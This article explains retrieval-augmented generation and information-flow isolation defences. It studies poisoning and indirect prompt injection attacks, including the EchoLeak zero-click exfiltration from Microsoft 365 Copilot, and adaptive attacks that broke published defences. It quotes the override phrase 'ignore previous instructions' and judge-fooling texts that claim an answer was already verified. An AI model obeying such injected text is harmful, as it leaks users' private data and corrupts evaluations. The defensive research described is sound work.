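# Semantic retrieval and information-flow isolation in language-model systems

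## How retrieval and isolation work, and why they conflict

A large language model answers by continuing the text it has received, one word or word fragment at a time. Its training ended on some date, and it has no access to a company's contracts or a person's email unless somebody puts them in its input. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Semantic retrieval matches documents by meaning, so a question about sick pay can turn up a page headed "Absence through illness" even if they share few words.

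Anyone who can publish a web page, send an email or edit a shared file can also write text that such a system will later retrieve. The risk is greater in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent's model can call tools, which are programs that send mail, change files or run code. Information-flow isolation refers to defences that keep text from untrusted sources away from the parts of the system that choose and carry out actions. These defences conflict with retrieval because retrieved text helps only by influencing the model, and isolation blocks that influence.

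### From documents to a context

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into chunks, often a few hundred words long, and an embedding model (a neural network trained for the purpose) turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. Chunks on similar topics get similar lists. When a question arrives, the same model embeds it, the software scores the chunks against it, and the k best-scoring chunks go into the context, which is all the text the language model receives for one response. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a pipeline that runs from raw sources through indexing, retrieval and reranking (a second sorting of the candidates) to context assembly. The embeddings are used only for the search, and the language model receives the full text of the selected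 chunks.

The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding q and the chunk's embedding c:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. In this example, a question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). Every vector below has length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the score is a sum of two products.

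| Chunk | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's chunk | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Honest chunk | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Unrelated chunk | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.60 |

If k is 1, the model reads only the attacker's chunk. If k is 2, it reads both, with the attacker's first. The similarity score measures how closely a chunk matches the question's topic, regardless of who wrote it or why, so a false statement can score high. The attacker also has an advantage because they word their chunk to match the question, while the honest author was writing to explain something to colleagues.

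The crudest way to do that is to copy the question into the text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example that opens with "What century do we live in?" and then claims that many outdated sources give the 21st century, but the latest data confirm the 19th. Keyword search is also vulnerable, because the copied question contains the same keywords as the user's. *MemLineage* (2026), which deals with agents' stored memories, treats semantic and keyword search alike for security purposes because both put a limited selection of stored text into the next prompt.

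A large amount of honest text offers little protection, because only the top k chunks reach the model. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested this on NQ, a standard set of search questions, with a collection of 2,681,468 clean texts. Adding five planted texts per target question, or about one for every 536,000 clean texts, made the system return the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the targeted questions.

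Most work on defences targets later stages of the pipeline. Xu and colleagues classified 42 attacks that plant content before retrieval but only 4 defences that act at that point, by checking what enters the collection and where it came from. Many of the later defences look for text that stands out, but poisoned text does not stand out if it is written to be fluent and to fit the collection.

### One sequence of tokens

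*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how chat software typically stores a conversation as a list of messages, each tagged with a role that marks it as, for example, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, or the result of a tool call. Before every response, the software joins the list into a single string. The model processes this string, including the role tags, as one sequence of tokens (word fragments).

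Other computer systems solved a similar problem by keeping commands and data physically or logically apart. For example, a database can accept a query with blanks and receive the user's values separately, so that it treats any command inside a value as data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, points out that language models have no equivalent separation in their input. Developers can put delimiters around retrieved text, and models can be trained to respect them, but the paper reports that persistent attackers have repeatedly gotten past such separation.

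Indirect prompt injection exploits the shared sequence. The attacker places instructions in content that the system will later retrieve, and the model follows them as if they came from the user or the developer. Some researchers call it direct injection when the attacker types the prompt. In a common example, an email contains a line telling the assistant to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. When the owner asks for a summary of recent mail, the assistant forwards that message. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early study of the problem in working applications, demonstrated a two-stage version. The first injection was in the middle of a full Wikipedia article, and the second, which carried the rest of the attack, was in the results of a particular search query. Another injection worked while encoded in Base64, a scheme that turns words into strings of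 letters and digits, so a filter that looks for suspicious phrases would have found none.

Knowledge poisoning needs no instruction. The attacker places false statements in the document collection and the model repeats them, as with the text about the 19th century above. A model that had learned never to follow instructions in retrieved documents would still give the wrong century, because RAG systems are designed to rely on the documents over the model's own training. One document can carry both attacks, and Xu and colleagues list several attacks that plant commands under poisoning, since their scheme classifies attacks by where the attacker first acts. Which defence works, though, depends on whether the planted text contains an instruction or a false statement.

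### Labels, and what happens when they mix

One response to both attacks is to use a classifier or another language model to inspect the text and discard whatever looks malicious. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) call this an arms race that guarantees nothing, since attackers respond to each detector with a new way to evade it. They favour judging text by where it came from, regardless of what it contains.

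An information-flow control (IFC) system labels each piece of data by source and sensitivity, computes labels for everything derived from it, and blocks flows that the labels forbid. An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), where untrusted means an attacker could have written it. A confidentiality label records who may read the data. The simplest version has two values, public (L, for low) and secret (H, for high).

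The mathematics comes from Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, which showed that under modest assumptions such labels form a lattice. A lattice here is a set of labels, ordered from less to more restrictive, in which any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A result computed from data labelled A and data labelled B must carry the join of A and B, written A ⊔ B. Denning argues that if a program could put a + b somewhere that a alone may not go, it could set b to zero and reveal a there. The label of the sum must therefore be at least as restrictive as the label of each part.

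For integrity, the join gives T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U, so a context with nine retrieved chunks from the company's own legal department and one from a supplier is untrusted as a whole. For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues use sets of authorised readers, and the join is their intersection. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read anything computed from both, since {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}. Adding more documents can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged.

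In a conventional program, labels can follow individual variables, so a value that never touched the supplier's data keeps its T. In a language model, every token in the context may have affected every token of the response. Costa and colleagues and Garby and colleagues therefore both start from the cautious rule that the response gets the join of the labels on everything the model read. If the system also follows the common security policy that an agent may take a consequential action only on the basis of trusted data, the supplier's chunk stops the agent from sending an email, even if the chunk was irrelevant and the model didn't use it.

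This is called label creep, the spread of the most restrictive label to everything computed from mixed inputs, until little is permitted. The problem long predates language models. Denning described systems of the 1970s in which a process took on the join of the labels of every file it had opened, and its label never came down. *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems* (2015) gives the example of a program that, once it has looked at a secret, may no longer write the number 42 to a public channel, although 42 has nothing to do with the secret. Agents are especially prone to label creep because they carry their conversation history forward. The first untrusted search result raises the label of the history, and every later step starts with that raised label.

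Two recent papers suggest that much of this caution is unnecessary. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that tracking by FIDES, an IFC planner from Microsoft, raised a false alarm in 94 of 140 test scenarios where no untrusted content propagated. The paper's own tracker raised one, but this comparison is not independent. *Sightline* (2026) defines label creep as only the labels that come from inputs with no real influence on a tool call, and it estimates from the data which inputs had influence. On an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the creep, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. Any misses are a problem for a defence that promises guarantees, because an attacker will look for exactly the flows that the estimator overlooks.

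A system can also lower a label deliberately. Endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted, and declassification lets confidential data out. For example, a person might confirm a bank account number from an invoice so that the agent may use it, or a policy might accept only a yes or no from an untrusted document because an attacker can do little with one bit. Every practical system makes such exceptions, and each is a gap in the isolation. Garby and colleagues object that when the exceptions are part of general policies, an auditor examining a particular run cannot tell an intended release from a leak.

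Endorsement also doesn't establish that data is correct, which matters for knowledge poisoning. A trusted label records where data came from or who approved it. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) states that trust "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness". The basic policies in Costa and colleagues' framework guard tool calls and treat a reply to the user as harmless, so an untrusted chunk that gives the wrong century can go into an answer without breaking any rule.

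### A planner that never reads the text

If reading one untrusted chunk taints everything afterwards, another model could do the reading. The software developer Simon Willison described this approach in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), a blog post that most later designs cite. A privileged model acts as the planner, the part of an agent that decides which tools to call and in what order. It takes the user's request and calls the tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take control of it at any moment. The controller, which is ordinary software, sits between the two models.

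Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model, which receives only that name, requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the real text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and reports that it is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display $VAR2 to the user. An instruction hidden in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot act on it.

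Willison allowed one exception, for a quarantined model that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the output is exactly one of those categories and pass it on, because a category name cannot contain an attack. Any other output must stay hidden behind its variable name. In *SPA* (2026), the quarantined model's output inherits the labels of its inputs, so passing untrusted text through the model does not make it trusted.

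Even if the planning model never reads untrusted text, an attacker may still control the data its plan uses. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a privileged model that has a quarantined one find an email address in a document and then sends a message to $VAR, whatever it contains. The plan is what the user wanted, but the address may be the attacker's. Willison later credited CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, with addressing a flaw in his pattern. CaMeL turns the user's command into a small program and checks at each step that data goes only where it should.

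Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad", meaning that it was complicated to build and unpleasant to use. He thought asking the user to approve each action would work even worse, because people learn to click OK without looking. Later measurements support the concern about lost usefulness. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility, the share of legitimate tasks it completes, on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark that mixes ordinary errands with injection attacks. Jiang and colleagues cite a result from another benchmark, AgentDyn, where tasks change as the agent works and the CaMeL configurations completed none of them. Both papers advocate designs of their own, but one would still expect lower utility from a planner that commits to its steps before it has seen anything.

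### Where the two aims collide

Ranking requires processing the meaning of untrusted text. If a planner sees only the names $VAR1 to $VAR10 in place of ten emails, it can't tell which one is about the trip to Lisbon. Another component has to process the contents. That can be an embedding model or a quarantined model, as in the memory system of Jiang and colleagues, where a reader without tools searches the untrusted store and returns opaque references to what it found. The planner never sees the text, but the attacker's words still influence which reference it receives.

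Denning called this kind of influence an implicit flow. In the statement "if a = 0 then set b to 0", information about a reaches b even though the program never copies a, and this can happen even when the condition fails and b keeps its old value. A search over a mix of trusted and untrusted documents has the same form. A strict system must treat any action that depends on the search result as untrusted, even when the top document came from a trusted author, because an untrusted document could have ranked first instead. Few retrieval systems would be usable under that rule, so designers have to decide how much influence untrusted documents may have over the ranking.

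Answering a question well requires reading the text in full, but the safe channels out of quarantine carry little information. That is enough for some jobs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that gathers this month's invoices. One isolated model per file returns a yes or a no, so a malicious file can at worst pass for an invoice. But a yes or a no can't convey why a supplier missed a deadline, which takes an explanation with a condition attached and perhaps a correction two paragraphs later. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider a coding agent that sees outside documentation only as a rigid list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, and they concede that it loses the explanations and examples a programmer would want. Willison (2025), reviewing their paper, was not sure that even this was strict enough. He imagined a function called run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance(),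 whose name alone might prompt an agent to delete files. Systems that pass on short extracted claims, such as the claim cards of Cordon-MAS, are meant to let through more than a yes or a no but less than the full text.

Plain question answering can partly avoid this conflict. The quarantined model can read everything and write an answer, which the controller shows to the user without passing it to the planner. This loses little meaning, but the agent cannot use the answer in any later step, and a poisoned document still yields a false answer. Willison's 2023 post adds that a hijacked quarantined model can also manipulate the user, for instance with a cheerful message inviting them to paste a block of encoded private data into a stranger's website.

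Isolation is hardest when retrieved text contains instructions that the user wants followed. Costa and colleagues mention a request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The planner cannot know which tools it needs until it has read the tasks, and reading them means following instructions from stored data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists products that depend on agents following added instructions in this way, such as the tool descriptions of the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to outside services), Anthropic's Claude skills and the add-ons for the agent OpenClaw. Jiang and colleagues accept that blocking all influence from untrusted memories would also block legitimate tasks whose next step depends on what the agent recalls.

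Web browsers face a similar problem when a page loads a script from elsewhere, and they handle it tolerably well. The browser can usually identify the address a script came from, the site's owner has decided which scripts belong on the page, and sandboxes limit what embedded content can touch. An agent that finds an instruction in a document often has no reliable record of who wrote it, and there is no equivalent of the site's owner to decide which instructions belong. In 2023, Willison wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list with the action items from Julia's latest email, which requires letting the email's contents determine what goes on the list.

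## A failure in a deployed product: EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions using their own mail and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based on public material, reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak private data by sending an employee a single email. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question later, as users routinely do.

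Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft, which reserved the number CVE-2025-32711 for it in the public catalogue of security flaws on 9 April. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed it publicly on 11 June. In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft states that it has fully mitigated the problem and that customers don't need to do anything, but it doesn't describe what it changed.

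Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical) on CVSS, the standard severity scale, while the US standards institute NIST gave it 7.5 (high). According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, both scored the flaw as exploitable over a network without an account or any help from the victim, and the loss of confidentiality as high. Only Microsoft scored the attack as reaching beyond the security scope of the vulnerable component. NIST may have reasoned that Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read. For the same reason, permission-aware search, which hides documents a user has no right to see, would not have prevented the leak.

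Nobody has shown that an attacker used EchoLeak against a real organisation. Aim built a working demonstration, Microsoft marked the flaw as not exploited, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's report on its discovery, relays Microsoft's confirmation that no customers were affected. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on agents, contradicts Microsoft and Aim by describing EchoLeak as an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration". However, the evidence against exploitation comes largely from Microsoft, which runs the service, and a victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

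### From an outsider's email to a private file

Only employees could put questions to Copilot, but anyone could add text to the mailboxes it searched. With the labels from the previous section, the flow looks like this:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email, which lands in the mailbox. An information-flow control system would label it untrusted.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question. The search returns part of the email along with internal documents.
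3. The software puts all of this into one context. The join of the labels is now untrusted, because of the email, and confidential, because of the documents.
4. The model follows the instructions in the email and writes private data into its answer, in a form that makes the user's browser contact an outside server. The request carries the data and leaves through a domain that Microsoft's rules permitted.

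The attacker could obtain anything in the context, including retrieved files, earlier messages in the chat and details such as the user's name. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open files for it.

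Microsoft had several defences along this route. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, a filter removed outside links from answers, a list restricted the domains from which the page could load images, and citations showed the user which sources an answer came from. Aim got past all of them. As Ravia describes them, they applied to either the incoming email or the outgoing answer, and none depended on whether an outsider's text had shared a context with private files.

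Aim presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click flaw of its kind in a widely used AI product. In a note on *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison considered it an extended variant of an attack, already seen in a dozen products, that leaks private data in a link's URL.

### What the search contributed

The attack fails if the search never returns the email. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, the attackers knew the target questions and could write text to match them, but someone emailing a stranger has to guess what the recipient will ask. Ravia explains this difficulty in terms of embeddings, although Aim did not know how Copilot's search engine worked and only assumed that it compared embeddings.

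A short email about one subject has a single embedding, so only questions close to that subject will retrieve it. A longer email becomes several chunks, c₁ to cₙ, and its best score against a question q is

max cos(q, cᵢ), taken over i = 1, …, n

Adding a chunk can raise this maximum but never lower it. In the two-number example from the previous section, an email with one chunk at (1, 0) scores 0.60 against the question at (0.6, 0.8). Adding a second chunk at (0.8, 0.6) raises its best score to 0.96.

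Aim sent one long email with parts on different subjects that employees were likely to ask about. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but he gives no retrieval rate. The sender therefore needed no access to the company's systems or knowledge of its files, only a reasonable guess at what employees ask about. Research on the target would have improved that guess, but generic office subjects were enough in Aim's demonstration.

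Aim also considered altering a text so that its embedding changed while a language model could still understand it. On one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, which was below the score for two phrases on unrelated subjects. Aim did not use this method because it did not know which embedding model Copilot used. The result still matters for defences that use embeddings to find suspicious text, because an embedding can fail to reflect what the language model will understand.

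GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise that the security company Noma disclosed in December 2025, relied on retrieval in the same way. Noma told SecurityWeek that an attacker could share a document about budgets with hidden instructions. When any employee later searched for budgets, the assistant would retrieve the document and follow the instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that the data got out in a similar way, with the employee's browser sending it while loading an image.

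### Where a label check would have stopped it

The software could keep an outsider's email separate from internal documents when it assembles the context. Reddy and Gujral recommend dividing the searchable material into tiers by source and drawing each answer from a single tier. Answers would use internal material by default and include outside content only when the user explicitly asks for it. They argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects.

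Alternatively, the software could let the material mix and check the answer before releasing it. Under the reader labels described earlier, an answer based on employee-only documents must not go to an outsider's server, no matter who asked for it. This works only if the system recognizes that displaying an answer can leak data. In EchoLeak, Copilot replied to the user and the browser made the request that sent the data out, so a policy that checked only tool calls would have missed the leak.

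The table applies the two checks to some invented requests.

| Request | Keep outside email and internal files apart | Keep internal data from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the supplier's latest email | Allowed | Allowed |
| Compare the supplier's offer with our budget | Blocked | Allowed |
| Send the supplier the delivery date in our project plan | Allowed | Blocked until someone approves it |
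| A work question that happens to retrieve a planted email | Email left out | Answer shown, outward request blocked |

The comparison with the budget is ordinary work for a purchasing department, and such requests are a large part of the reason to search mail and files together. An exception for explicit requests would make the comparison possible again, but it would put the supplier's email in the same context as the budget. If an attacker had taken over the supplier's account, the separation would no longer protect the budget. The exit check keeps the assistant more useful, but the planted email can still distort the answer the employee reads.

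Reddy and Gujral did not test these defences or reproduce the attack, so their table of which measures should stop which steps is theoretical. The table also supports a weaker claim than their phrase "fails by design". It lists separation by source as preventing the scope violation but not the final leak, which other measures, such as tighter limits on what the browser may load, are meant to prevent.

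Some customers may already have had a crude version of the separation. Aim Security's short Q&A, *EchoLeak*, says that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email, but Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. The option may have come with the fix, since Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches added ways to restrict the use of outside communications in certain contexts. They acknowledge that Copilot might then miss relevant information. They also describe a change that strips some links and embedded images from external email. This removes material an attacker could use, but the rest of the email still enters the context.

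### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Five days after the disclosure, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advised users not to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, because an attacker can steal data from a system that has all three. He counted Copilot among several recent examples. Vendors had promptly fixed almost all the cases he had collected, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, but he warned that vendors cannot protect users who connect tools from different sources themselves.

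His idea of external communication covers EchoLeak because it includes loading an image or offering the user a link to click, as well as sending email. A developer who counts only the tools that send messages could wrongly conclude that an assistant like Copilot cannot send data to an outsider.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

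- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting a new session with a fresh context should not run on its own. It needs at least a person's approval or another reliable form of validation.

Meta's example is an email assistant, which can comply by giving up [A], [B] or [C]. Without [A], it may read only mail from trusted senders, such as close friends. Without [B], it has no access to sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment. Without [C], it may write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

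An assistant built on workplace search has less choice, since a single search of the mailbox and files gives it both [A] and [B]. Excluding mail from outsiders would hide what customers, suppliers and job applicants wrote, and excluding private data would defeat the purpose of the product. That leaves giving up [C]. If the assistant only answers questions, this is a modest sacrifice, since users might lose images and clickable links to outside pages. The sacrifice is much larger once people expect the assistant to reply to a customer or book a trip without asking them first. Microsoft had already tried to restrict outside links and images, so even the smaller sacrifice protects data only if developers find every way it can leave.

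Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. The agent could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before opening internal systems. That order doesn't suit an assistant whose first search returns outside mail and internal files together. The software would have to search them separately and select which to open first, possibly before determining which holds the answer.

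In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's version because his own covered only data theft, and injected instructions can also make an agent delete or alter things. In a comment posted as simonw, he objected that Meta's diagram labels untrusted input combined with the ability to change state as safe, even though that combination can cause harm without access to private data. He conceded that making an exception for it would make the rule less simple.

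The case for accepting these drawbacks depends on how badly filters perform. In the same post, Willison reviews *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) with attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Participants in a 500-person online competition defeated all 12. These findings are a reason not to rely solely on screening search results, however well a screen does against a fixed set of attacks.

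Meta acknowledges that its rule leaves some problems unsolved. It shares Willison's concern about users who approve warnings without reading them, and adds that approval is poorly suited to agents that work in the background. The rule is also not designed to prevent less severe results of injection, such as misinformation in a response.

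## Marking retrieved text as data within one context: the mock tool call study

A milder defence than separating outside email from internal files is to keep both in one context and mark the untrusted text as data, which the model may use as information but must not obey. This preserves more meaning than other kinds of isolation, because the model still reads every retrieved word. But no software outside the model enforces the boundary, so the protection depends entirely on how the model responds to the marks.

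### Delimiters, roles and trained channels

Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed spotlighting, the best-known marking method, in 2024. It changes the format of untrusted text by putting delimiters around it, inserting a marker between its words or encoding it, and it needs no retraining. The attack challenge behind *LLMail-Inject* (2025) wrapped emails in delimiters with a random ending, replaced the spaces with a short random string, and told the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. If the string were "^q", an injected line might read "Please^qforward^qthe^qtop^qmessage". The random parts make it harder for an attacker to forge a closing delimiter and continue as if the untrusted text had ended. A related method, sandwiching, repeats the user's task after the untrusted text.

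According to *PARSE* (2026), spotlighting adds no overhead and works against obvious injections, but gives the model no signal when the injected text resembles ordinary document content. It helps even less against knowledge poisoning, which does not require an injected instruction.

Message roles can also carry authority. Eric Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024 as a training objective in which system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank tool results. OpenAI's published specification for its models gives tool results "no authority". An agent usually receives retrieved documents as tool results, so a model that had fully learned the hierarchy would use the information in them without following any instructions they contain.

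StruQ and SecAlign, both from Sizhe Chen and colleagues, train the model to respect a boundary between the instruction part and the data part of its input. StruQ fine-tunes it on examples that include injections in the data part. SecAlign trains it on pairs of responses to an input containing an injection, making the response to the legitimate task more likely relative to the response to the injection.

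These methods did very well against fixed sets of attacks but failed against adaptive ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the paper on 12 broken defences that Willison reviewed, reports that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching on AgentDojo. An adaptive attack, in which a program repeatedly rewrites the injection and keeps the versions that work best, succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. It also raised the success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained along the lines of SecAlign, from 2% to 96%. Against StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model produce a fixed phrase, and succeeded in every case tested.

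The figures are not comparable across defences, because each test used the set-up from that defence's original paper. Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as marking the trusted text, so they may have tested a different variant from the one above. Even so, they saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without the prompt-based defences.

### Untrusted text inside a simulated tool call

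In a small test of roles for the SecAlign paper, the researchers put the data in the output of a dummy tool and the real instruction in the user's message. A simple "ignore previous instructions" attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded only 1% of the time. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, May 2026) tested the idea more thoroughly. A mock tool call is a record of a call that never took place. The developer writes it into the conversation and supplies the untrusted text as its result, so the text arrives in the role with the least authority. This defence would be easy to adopt because the major providers' interfaces already support tool results.

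Gros and Gleave expected it to make models harder to manipulate. They tested seven models as judges of other systems' answers, on three tasks:

- On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the judge compared an answer with a reference and marked it correct or incorrect. An attack succeeded if text without any solution was marked correct.
- On MT-Bench, the judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, and an attack succeeded with a score of 5 or more.
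- On Arena-Hard, the judge compared two answers, and the attacker's text had to beat a genuine answer from OpenAI's o3-mini.

Each model received the material in five layouts. The baseline put everything in one user message, and a second layout moved the judge's instructions to the system message. A third kept that arrangement but placed the untrusted answer in a mock tool call. The other two added a warning not to trust the answer, one without the tool call and one with it.

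For every combination, an attacking model searched for a text that would fool the judge. In each of seven rounds, it proposed a text and received the text's success rate on 20 questions. Gros and Gleave ran 18 such searches, using three attacking models, and tested the best text from each on 60 new questions. The searches therefore put roughly equal effort into attacking every layout. The table gives the average attack success rate on GSM8K, in per cent.

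| Judge | User message only | System and user | Mock tool call | System and user, with warning | Mock tool call, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 43 | 60 | 2 | 63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71 | 75 | 97 | 65 | 94 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 58 | 66 | 91 | 36 | 28 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 57 | 91 | 52 | 85 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48 | 26 | 53 | 34 | 15 |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 50 | 52 | 80 | 36 | 68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89 | 91 | 100 | 81 | 99 |

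The mock tool call often made the judge easier to fool. Gros and Gleave made 60 comparisons across all three tasks between a layout with the tool call and one without. Attacks were clearly more successful with the tool call in 29 of them and clearly less successful in one, which was Gemma on GSM8K with warnings. The other 30 showed no clear difference. A plain warning cut attack success against GPT-5.4 from 43% to 2%, but it helped most models less.

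The effect was weaker on the other tasks. MT-Bench gave mixed results, partly because the standard software accepts the first score in the judge's output, even if the judge is only quoting the attacker. When Gros and Gleave repeated the experiment using the last score instead, attacks succeeded less often against most models, but the mock tool call still raised the success rate in 11 of 18 comparisons. On Arena-Hard, most attacks failed in every layout, except against Qwen3-8B.

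The layouts had little effect on ordinary performance. On GSM8K with honest answers, every judge was at least 99.5% accurate in all five layouts. The main exception was Qwen3-8B on Arena-Hard, which preferred the weaker of two honest answers 16% of the time with system and user messages and 33% with the tool call. Gros and Gleave excluded Haiku's MT-Bench results from the comparisons because its output format varied with the layout.

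Many of the successful texts claimed that some process had already verified the answer. Gros and Gleave suspect that models give more weight to such a claim in a tool result because tools are usually a reliable source of facts during training. If they are right, this complicates retrieval, because a model using RAG has to rely on the facts its tools return without following any instructions that come with them. A statement like "this answer has been verified" can change the outcome without giving an order.

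The study did not test document retrieval or agents that take actions, and each attack used one fixed text for all questions. It also used the models' default settings. When Gros and Gleave replayed the GSM8K attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning effort, the success rate fell to 27% with the tool call and 25% with everything in the user message, so the gap almost disappeared. They had not optimised the attacks for that setting, and a new search might have found stronger ones.

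### Whether models represent the boundary

Researchers can look for the boundary inside a model by examining its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from these states. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags for five different roles and trained probes to identify the role. Because the passages were the same for every role, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

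The researchers then put user messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. If the tags determined how the model represented the text, the probe should have identified it as tool output. But the style of the text had more influence than the tags. In four models, the probe assigned an average probability of 76% to 88% to the user role and never more than 20% to the tool role.

This confusion also predicted whether injections worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the same command appeared in web pages with various introductions, some of which claimed that the user had written it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time in the group where the rating was highest. The association held even among introductions that claimed to come from the user. Ye and colleagues tested models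 of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may distinguish the roles better.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, asked whether a model registers that it has just read an injection. They trained probes on agents' hidden states immediately before each response, labelling a state as exposed if the latest tool result contained an attack. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h:

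z = w · h + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training. The best probes for eight models had AUROCs between 0.934 and 0.979 on attacks, tasks and system prompts absent from training. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exposed state scores higher than a randomly chosen unexposed one, so guessing would give 0.5. For the two models tested against adaptive attacks, the probes still worked when the attacks had hijacked the agent.

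A model can therefore carry information that would reveal an attack and still comply with it. The probes do not show that the model uses this information, or that it separates trusted from untrusted text in general. Dong and colleagues used them to trigger a short passage of cautionary reasoning, which reduced attack success on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Adding the passage at every step, regardless of the probe, reduced it to 3.6%, so the reasoning provided most of the protection. The probe mainly limited disruption to ordinary tasks. The agent completed 69.1% of them with the probe, compared with 54.3% when the passage was added at every step.

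In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed models' hidden states to find where a model commits to following an injection. They gave five models the role of a customer service agent and tried to make them abandon it. When a model complied, they reran it and replaced the hidden state at one layer with the average from runs in which the model had resisted. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a probe could detect an attack from the first layer onwards, but replacing the state had little effect before layer 19. Replacing it at layer 24 turned compliance into refusal about 90% of the time.

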